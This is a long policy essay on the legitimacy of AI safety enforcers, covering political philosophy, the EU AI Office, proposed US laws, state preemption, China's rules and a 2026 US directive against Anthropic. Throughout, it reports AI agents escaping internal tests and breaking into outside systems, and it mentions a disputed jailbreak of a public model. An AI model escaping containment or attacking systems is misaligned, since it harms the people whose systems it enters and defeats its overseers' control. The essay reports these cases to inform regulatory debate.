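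*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Its example is COMPAS, a program that informs decisions in American courts about whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. The Panel's members could do something similar on a larger scale, since a small change in how they measured danger would change which models were available in every country.

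Leaving the decisions to companies does not solve the problem. Lazar argues in the lecture that AI companies already decide safety questions alone and out of public view, in ways that would fail even loose standards of procedure and authority. Even if the Panel is illegitimate, it might be better than this.

### The rule of law and impartial judgment

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler can fail to make law at all. Rules must be general, covering kinds of conduct rather than named targets. They must be public, and officials must not use them to punish acts committed before the rules were made. Fuller also wanted rules to be clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials to follow them.

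To make a rule in this sense, the Panel would have to publish, for example, a standard on how much help a model may give with building weapons, and a test for measuring it. An order to block one company's new model would not qualify. Such rules are difficult to write in advance because new models can do things that nobody foresaw. A developer could fairly complain if the Panel fined it for failing to foresee such an ability, but it would have less reason to complain about a short pause while the Panel wrote a rule and applied it to everyone. Fuller's demands therefore weigh more heavily against penalties than against pauses that really are temporary.

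Under an older principle, nobody may judge their own case. The best-known English example concerned a body of experts, the College of Physicians in London, which had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence and kept half of such fines. In Dr Bonham's Case (1610), the judge Edward Coke held that the College could not be both judge and party.

The Panel resembles the College, since its members would decide who may practise their own former trade. They might still own shares in their old companies, hope to return to them or bear them a grudge. The usual remedy is for a judge with such ties to stand aside. But if everyone who had worked for the accused developer stood aside, former employees of its rivals would decide the case. Complaints about the Panel itself would have no impartial judge unless someone outside it could hear appeals.

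### Where the tests disagree

Two other possible enforcers illustrate the conflict. One is a treaty body set up by democracies. It publishes its reasons, but its staff are worse than developers at judging models. The other is a skilled agency that one country's legislature creates and that blocks models worldwide.

| Test | The Panel | Treaty body with weak staff | One country's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
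| Consent of everyone it binds | No | No, only governments agreed | No |
| Raz's service conception | Yes, over developers that judge worse than it does | Only where coordination matters more than accuracy | Yes, on the same terms as the Panel |
| Christiano's public equality | No | Partly, through national legislatures | Yes at home, no abroad |
| Buchanan and Keohane's standard | No, for lack of democratic consent | Doubtful, because the benefit is small | Probably not, unless other democracies agree |

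The Panel does better than the treaty body on Raz's test but worse on Christiano's. Fuller's requirements and the ban on judging one's own case do not favour any of the three, because any of them could publish its rules and submit to outside appeals.

An enforcer could still be legitimate despite these conflicts. A treaty body with excellent staff, published rules and an independent court of appeal could pass every test here except universal consent, which almost no institution has. The conflicts become serious when no such body exists and someone proposes using a skilled one without a mandate, usually arguing that its members know best and that there is no time to wait.

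### The expertise argument

*Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the general argument for rule by those who know best. Applied to AI, it runs:

1. There are right and wrong answers about which models are too dangerous to release.
2. A small group, mostly people who have built such models, knows these answers better than others do.
3. Those who know the answers should have the authority to enforce them.
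4. Therefore people who have built such models should police AI.

The claim about superior knowledge is only partly true. Former laboratory staff may know better than others how likely a model is to help an attacker, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should bear for faster medical research, which is a moral question. Even their technical judgment can be wrong, as OpenAI's leaders showed in July when they missed the significance of their agents' messages.

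In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), David Estlund rejects the inference from knowledge to authority: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being correct entitled people to rule, then whether Catholics were entitled to govern everyone else would depend on whether Catholicism was true. And if Catholics were powerful enough, they alone would get to decide whether it was. The Panel would be in the same position, because it would have the power to act on its own opinion of its expertise.

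Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of people, excluding those with crazy or vicious views, could accept the claim to expertise. Reasonable doubts count against that claim even if they are mistaken. Someone could reasonably suspect that staff at AI laboratories also share traits that distort their judgment, such as wealth that depends on AI companies or an unusually strong belief in what AI will do.

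Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's requirement would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system, because reasonable people have doubts about those too. Estlund would probably reply that rule by experts ranks some citizens above others, whereas equal voting does not. This reply may exempt democracy from the objection, but it assumes that imposing a ranking people reject is worse than imposing a decision they reject.

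In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff replies that an expert's authority makes up for faults in the judgment of those who obey, and that it fails if obedience brings back very similar faults. His argument does not depend on what people could accept. A developer might obey the Panel because profit biases its own judgment. If the Panel's members owned shares in a competitor, the developer would only exchange one financial bias for another.

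Jason Brennan accepts that knowledge does not entitle anyone to rule, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling. His argument, a reply to Estlund discussed in the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, is about voters, but it fits enforcers better. An official who cannot understand a safety test should not decide whether a model has passed it. Enforcers must therefore be competent, but this does not settle who should appoint them.

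If superior knowledge did confer authority, a sufficiently capable AI system would have a better claim than any human. Rost finds that government by such a system would structurally fail four of six conditions for good government. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the system's remit and making the arrangement robust under stress, but citizens would still be unable to follow the system's reasons or effectively contest its decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit regards the inability to contest decisions as a loss of freedom even under a kind ruler, because it leaves people dependent on the ruler's goodwill. Members of the public could be in much the same position under a secretive human Panel, although they might at least find other experts to check its work.

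A surgeon needs training to operate, but training does not entitle her to operate on a patient who refuses. She may operate without asking if the patient is unconscious and dying. Defenders of the Panel could make a similar argument about AI.

### The emergency argument

1. Some future model could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
2. Only a body able to block models worldwide could prevent it.
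3. There would be no time to obtain the consent of everyone affected.
4. When an end is urgent enough, a body may use the force necessary to achieve it without consent.
5. Therefore the Panel may block models without consent.

Functionalists argue that urgency can replace consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a state may enforce its rules when this is necessary for certain morally mandatory ends, such as rescuing people from violence and disorder. Critics reply that some rights must be respected even when the ends are urgent. Simmons imagines a state that annexes its neighbour and then governs it well. Most people would still think the annexation wrong, although functionalists can answer that real annexations nearly always involve injustice and violence.

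Simmons also objects that the urgency of a goal does not establish which body should pursue it. Amnesty International does valuable work on human rights, but it has no right to charge people dues they never agreed to pay. Similarly, the need for someone to stop a dangerous model does not show that the Panel should do it. Functionalists answer that some problems need a single coordinator, and that whoever can fill that role may do so. But then the Panel's claim to authority would last only until a body with a better mandate could take over.

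Buchanan and Keohane would tolerate an institution's failure of moral acceptability, benefit or integrity if there were no feasible alternative, if going without the institution would be bad enough, and if it was able and willing to correct the failure. In their view, an institution that gives important protection to human rights could be excused for lacking integrity, but one that makes trade freer could not be excused for human rights abuses. A body that invoked a catastrophe to block AI models for commercial reasons would not be excused on these grounds.

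Someone must also decide whether an emergency exists. If the Panel decides, it is the judge in its own case, because declaring an emergency gives it power. Its claim would also rest on its members' expertise, so Estlund's question would arise again in a different form. The Roman republic separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to deal with it. A consul, normally at the Senate's request, named a dictator to handle the crisis, and the dictator served for at most six months. An AI enforcer could likewise be required to persuade an outside court or legislature that a danger was real. If minutes mattered, it could act first and seek confirmation within days.

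The end of the emergency is harder to define because, unlike a flood, the danger from powerful AI may last as long as people can build it. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand. Under the argument from emergency, however, missing consent is excused only while there is no time to ask for it. After some months there is time, even if the danger remains, so a Panel could not use the emergency to excuse still having no mandate after two years.

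A less intrusive enforcer might be enough. The break-ins of summer 2026 came from tests that developers had failed to seal off, and an inspector with the power to halt an unsafe test could have dealt with that without blocking any model. Blocking can also do harm, since a cautious Panel might have blocked the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack.

The emergency argument applies best to the release of an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded copies, nobody can recall them all, so inspection afterwards comes too late. If there were strong evidence of catastrophic danger, the argument could support delaying that release for a short time while an outside body reviewed the evidence, but it would not support a standing power over every model in the world.

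### Who is entitled to a justification

A block directly burdens developers, so they have an obvious claim to see the reasons for it and respond. But an enforcer should not be accountable to developers alone, because its decisions also affect other people. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its largest donors, and that this does not ensure that the people affected by its decisions are heard.

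Users lose services when an enforcer blocks a model and run risks when the enforcer leaves it available. Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a governed community must be able to tell that those who govern them do so legitimately. Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who needs it. A technical report might satisfy the developer of a blocked model but mean little to the patients of a hospital that relied on the model.

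In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes that decisions with serious consequences come with a short letter in plain language and a predictable way to have the decision reviewed. Where individual decisions can't be explained, he proposes that the enforcer publish stable principles on what it will and will not do, which could help when the evidence is secret. Abiri is writing about whether people accept authority, and he warns that good results and fair procedures may not be enough to secure that acceptance. Meta built a court-like Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. In his view, such a body can make the way a company uses its power more acceptable, but cannot explain why the company should have that power.

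People abroad have the weakest voice. An American law that blocked a model worldwide could take it away from a clinic in Kenya, and an American decision to allow the model could expose the clinic's patients to its risks. Those patients have no vote in the United States. Buchanan and Keohane see this as a general flaw of democracies, whose governments answer to their own citizens. Christiano also holds that separate societies have some moral reason to include one another in their decisions. Giving everyone on earth an equal vote is not feasible, but foreigners could have a right to comment on proposed rules and to appeal against a block. Buchanan and Keohane would rely heavily on independent groups that gather information about an institution and publicise its failures. Such groups could speak up for the Kenyan patients only if the enforcer let them see what it was doing, and even then they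 could not overrule it.

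## Regulators created by statute

Unlike the imaginary Panel, the European Union's AI Office has the backing of a legislature. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to investigate and penalise companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The United States has no federal regulator of this kind, although members of Congress and Anthropic have drafted laws that would give federal bodies some of the same powers.

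Such a law has to set how early the regulator may step in. Regulators of medicines and aircraft do much of their checking before a product goes on sale. That approach suits AI badly because AI can cause harm before it is released. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. A regulator that could act only on releases would have had no authority over how OpenAI ran the test.

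### A case before the AI Office

Suppose a developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion a year finds that one of its AI agents has escaped from a test and broken into the computers of a hospital in Lyon. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document that model. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

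The Office might learn of the escape from the company, a complaint or the panel of independent scientists that advises it. It would probably start by requesting information from the company. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring the request or giving an incomplete or misleading answer, even if it never proves another breach. California says OpenAI gave thin answers to the state's subpoenas, and similar answers to the Commission could lead to a fine.

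If the documents left doubts, the Office could test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. It can request access through the interface that customers' software uses, or deeper access that includes the source code. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. Interviews with engineers would most likely happen at this stage. They can reveal information missing from the logs, such as whether anyone saw a warning and failed to understand it.

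The Commission could then ask the company to correct the breach or reduce a risk. If the company offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. In more serious cases, the Commission can ask the company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it, or recall it. Under the Act these are requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one.

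Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For one with €100 million, it would allow a fine of 15% of turnover, so the Act can penalize small providers proportionally more than large ones.

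The maximum fine of €600 million is about 11 days of the company's sales. If the Office caught one such breach in three, the expected cost of a breach would be at most €200 million, and a company that stood to gain more than that by skimping on safety could still expect to profit. Losing access to the EU market is a bigger threat. If a quarter of the company's sales came from the EU, a complete ban on selling there would cost it about €417 million a month in revenue, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine in about six weeks.

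Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts in Luxembourg, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Going to court does not automatically suspend the decision, so a withdrawn model would normally stay off the market until the judges ruled.

The Act punishes some practices more heavily. Since 2 December it has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For the same company, 7% would be €1.4 billion. National authorities share enforcement of the ban with the AI Office, and victims can also go straight to court.

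### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and interprets the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

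In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, including any effects on organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company has yet faced a public finding or a fine.

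Legal uncertainty may be one reason for caution. When Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared in October, it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources say the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model already on sale, and Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that one of the two models OpenAI named was its flagship, Sol.

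The 36 people in that title make up the unit that evaluates models. Dagens PS, a Swedish business newspaper, reports that the whole Office has about 145 staff. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet that about 35 of them supervise the most powerful models, and adds that this work will probably require more than 150 people. Recruitment is slow because the EU's fixed pay scales can't match industry salaries.

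If 36 officials divided up the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched for break-ins, each would have about 3,900 to read, from a single company. The Office will therefore depend on companies' own searches, or on software that reads the runs, for most of what it knows about internal tests. More staff could check a sample of what companies report, which is probably the most useful work the Office could give them.

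People also disagree about what such a small team should work on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns in Dagens PS against devoting the whole team to cyberattacks and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. The Act also covers wider harms to society, which a regulator that pursued only dramatic cases would neglect. But if the 36 people had to cover every risk in the Act, they might not be able to investigate any of them properly.

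### A regulator inside a political body

The Commission enforces the AI Act, but it also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade deals. Its commissioners owe their jobs to national governments and the European Parliament. An American company might therefore suspect it of punishing foreign firms to help European ones, and Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws this way. A European citizen might fear that the Commission will drop a good case to avoid a trade war. The Trump administration reacted angrily to a fine on Google in July, according to Dagens PS. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, worries that the administration will treat AI enforcement as an attack on American business.

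The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. This offers some protection, but the same commissioners can still weigh an AI case and a tariff negotiation at the same time. The AI Act holds national AI authorities to a stricter standard, requiring them to use their powers independently and impartially. The AI Office has no comparable separation from the Commission.

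Defenders of the arrangement can point out that judges can annul a decision that lacks evidence or treats similar companies differently without good reason, and that the company has a right to answer the case against it. The Commission has also drafted more detailed rules for proceedings about AI systems, as distinct from the general-purpose models underneath them. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports the proposed rules on access to the case file and on how long the Commission has to act. The institute, which campaigns for AI safety, wants stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

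These safeguards help the American company more than the European citizen. A court can review a fine, but if the Commission goes no further than asking questions, there is usually no decision to challenge. Court review can also be very slow. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and the litigation lasted until 2024. An agency with its own board would be better protected against trade pressure, though it would still need money from the Commission's budget and would be one step further from anyone voters can remove.

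### Blocking power in four American proposals

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. The main proposals differ most in who could stop a model and in what happens if officials do nothing.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Nobody, on its sponsors' summary | None given | The developer carries on, subject to audits and reports |
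| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | The model stays available |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA), in effect, through recommendations | Cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers | The developer may release once the deadline has passed |
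| Amodei's principles | Regulators | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that outrun safety measures | A new model still waits 60–90 days before helping to build its successors |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to the sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its provisions cover published information on each model, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. Based on that summary, a developer with a bad audit would face bad publicity and perhaps penalties, but an order to stop would require another law.

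Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defends the bill as targeted and says it leaves start-ups alone. A safety group objected to the earlier discussion draft, telling Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Some of the people most worried about those dangers now call the FRONTIER Act the better option, because in October they saw an alternative they liked less.

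That alternative was a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers and that Politico published on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the main terms. Independent evaluators would examine each developer and notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The department could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

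In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The judge would decide every question afresh, without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Developers could pay the evaluators, who would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that break containment.

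A judge might well refuse to call a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people imminent, even though it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, twenty times the draft's threshold of 50. July's attack would probably not have met the threshold either, since nobody has suggested that it came close to $1 billion in damage.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered the critics on X. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply. Cimino considers the power to halt a model substantial and open to abuse, so he wants courts to apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. Anthropic took its damage threshold from California law, and he accepted that it might need revisiting. He also wrote that the draft leaves the government's national security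 powers in place. That seems to conflict with the ban on suspension by any other agency, and a final bill would have to make clear which is right.

Anthropic had some reason to fear abuse. The federal government had made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, without a statute written for the purpose. Mowshowitz takes that risk seriously but would let officials take a model down at once and argue about it in court afterwards rather than beforehand. He points out that the workplace safety law that Cimino offered as a comparison lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing the other side. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes Anthropic, long known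 for promoting safety, as on the defensive.

Anthropic's draft would also let only the Commerce Department bring cases to the court, so the judge could have nothing to decide if the department preferred not to act. The department has close dealings with the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on the department's investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company that it suspected of smuggling chips. Its agents worked on the case for months, until lawyers for Nvidia, which had sold Megaspeed chips, contacted them. The department then passed the case to the Justice Department. It maintains that it followed proper procedure.

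Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would give the decisive role to the NSA, the American agency for electronic spying and codebreaking. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the agency access to a model before its first release and after any substantial change. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

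Gottheimer mainly defends the government review by arguing that outside testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace it. He's probably right about evidence on weapons, much of which is secret. But secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the NSA was treating companies alike. The agency also has an interest of its own, since it breaks into foreign computers and might value a model that is good at it. The deadline protects developers from a regulator that delays its decision, but it can also let a dangerous model through when the reviewers are overworked. Because the review comes before release, it would not have covered OpenAI's test in July.

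Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further than his company's draft on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong, and argues for requiring them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles for a law on frontier developers:

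- They would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every company with access close to an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
- A much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop later ones, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
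- Regulators could stop training or deployment when a model's abilities passed certain thresholds without matching progress in safety.

A qualified agency would set the thresholds, but Amodei doesn't suggest any figures. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused. This is the only one of the four proposals that clearly lets a regulator step in during the kind of internal test that went wrong in July.

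Amodei argues for binding rules, as in aviation or medicine, because a single company that breaks a voluntary promise can endanger everyone. He had already used the federal aviation regulator as a model in a June essay covered by The Decoder. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replies that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave but none on the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), also expects the big laboratories to write the rules to suit themselves. His first point identifies a real gap. The second is weaker because the duties would fall on the big laboratories and exempt smaller companies, though a start-up that grew into a frontier developer would become subject to them.

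Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Anthropic has begun its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this badly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h near the edge of a canyon in thick fog. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the premise that careful operation can make the risks very small. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writing in a conservative magazine, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

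### Prospects in the new Congress

The elections of 3 November changed the prospects of all these proposals. Democrats will take over both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Democratic leaders to push for a bill even if the White House is unenthusiastic.

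A veto would be hard to override, because that takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would currently need 31 Republicans to join them in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance for a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation. His employer, the Cato Institute, generally favours less regulation. With the same vote counts, Congress could just as easily pass no law.

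Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would widen incident reporting and add audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to add authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Trahan has published an outline but no full text, so it is not yet clear whether her bill will give anyone that authority.

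### State laws and the dispute over preemption

States have also been passing laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it applies from January 2027. It allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. All three would lose much of their force if Congress preempted them by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

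Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from placing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. It would leave in place general law and rules that protect minors. Anthropic's draft would override much the same laws and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino later conceded that this language was not precise enough. Amodei's principles and Trahan's outline of 19 November would both let states be stricter than the federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that Trahan's "floor preemption" would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones.

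Supporters of federal preemption want companies to follow one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warns that states may define AI products differently and that small businesses will suffer most from the confusion (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. About $561 billion of that estimate is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

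A stronger argument for a single enforcer is that a frontier model is the same product everywhere. A developer can't easily train one version for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state may set the rules for people who can't vote there. Several states could also punish the same conduct, each setting its own penalty.

Supporters of state laws reply that if there is only one enforcer, its failure leaves the whole country without enforcement. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack while federal bodies were mostly asking questions. If only a federal department could have brought that case, its inaction would have ended the matter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, also objects to freezing state law for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines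 and let states deal with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Few in Congress wanted a long freeze in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Having many enforcers does not make them independent of Washington. Fiefia's own bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a Utah House committee without dissent, but then the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader calling it "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator in his party's primary and plans to reintroduce the bill.

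Floor preemption looks like the best compromise, since it guarantees a minimum everywhere and leaves a second enforcer if the first one fails. But someone has to decide which laws are more protective. If a state required developers to publish their safety tests, and federal law required them to report the results confidentially to expert officials, each government could claim that its law protected the public better. Judges would have to settle many such cases, and companies would meanwhile face the uncertainty that Schruers complains of. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggests that Congress reduce the problem by matching the strongest state protections in federal law, which would give states less reason to add their own.

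### Political content in China's rules

A statutory mandate can also serve openly political ends. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees online censorship, issued them with six other agencies under existing statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article forbids discrimination, violence and obscenity, so the same officials enforce both ordinary safety rules and political ones.

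The enforcement steps resemble those in the EU. A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Officials can inspect the service and require the provider to explain its training data. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, and officials can have rule-breaking foreign services blocked.

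A 2024 technical standard set numerical requirements for the political duties. Providers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on forbidden content, and at least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable. They also needed 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and 500 that it should answer, with a refusal rate of at most 5%. The questions it should answer had to include some on China's political system, history and heroes, so to pass, a model had to discuss these subjects acceptably rather than avoid politics altogether.

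The rules exempt research and services that are not open to the public in mainland China. An earlier draft required all output to be true and accurate, but the final text calls only for effective measures to make it more so. Supporters could argue that every country bans some content, and that people are entitled to rules that reflect their society's values. But Chinese citizens cannot vote out the party whose values the rules protect, so on Christiano's account they have little obligation to obey them.

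Fuller's requirements would not reveal the main problem with China's rules, which is that a provider may sue an agency only in courts that answer to the Communist Party. The rules are public, apply to every provider and exist in advance, although "core socialist values" is a vague standard. The EU's definition of systemic risk is also broad, since it includes harm to "society as a whole". A future Commission could try to stretch those words to cover political speech, but it would have to defend the attempt before judges it does not control.

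## Enforcement by executive order and negotiation

Congress has passed no law that lets officials block an AI model. But in June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models worldwide within hours. The department used export controls, which until then had affected AI almost entirely through the chip trade. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had used procurement law to punish the same company. In both cases, the executive branch made the demand, decided that Anthropic had fallen short and chose the penalty before any court reviewed the matter.

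### The June 2026 directive

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, Donald Trump signed a much milder executive order. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that it calls for a month of access to advanced models before their release. An earlier draft had called for 90 days. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump postponed signing that version after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser. The scheme was voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it.

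The letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. Mythos 5 was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for the general public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

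The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Sacks says a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, found a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards) that could make a cyberweapon work. He says officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic says the tester found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It says the government had known of them before the release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

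Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had little obvious reason to exaggerate. But a real jailbreak can still be no worse than those of rival models. An independent evaluator could have settled much of the dispute by trying the same technique on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. If the results had been similar, the department would have had to explain why it wrote only to Anthropic. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

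Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reports two other explanations in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Some people blame Anthropic's decision to share Mythos with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, and others see the letter as a continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Froman doubts that the real cause will ever become public.

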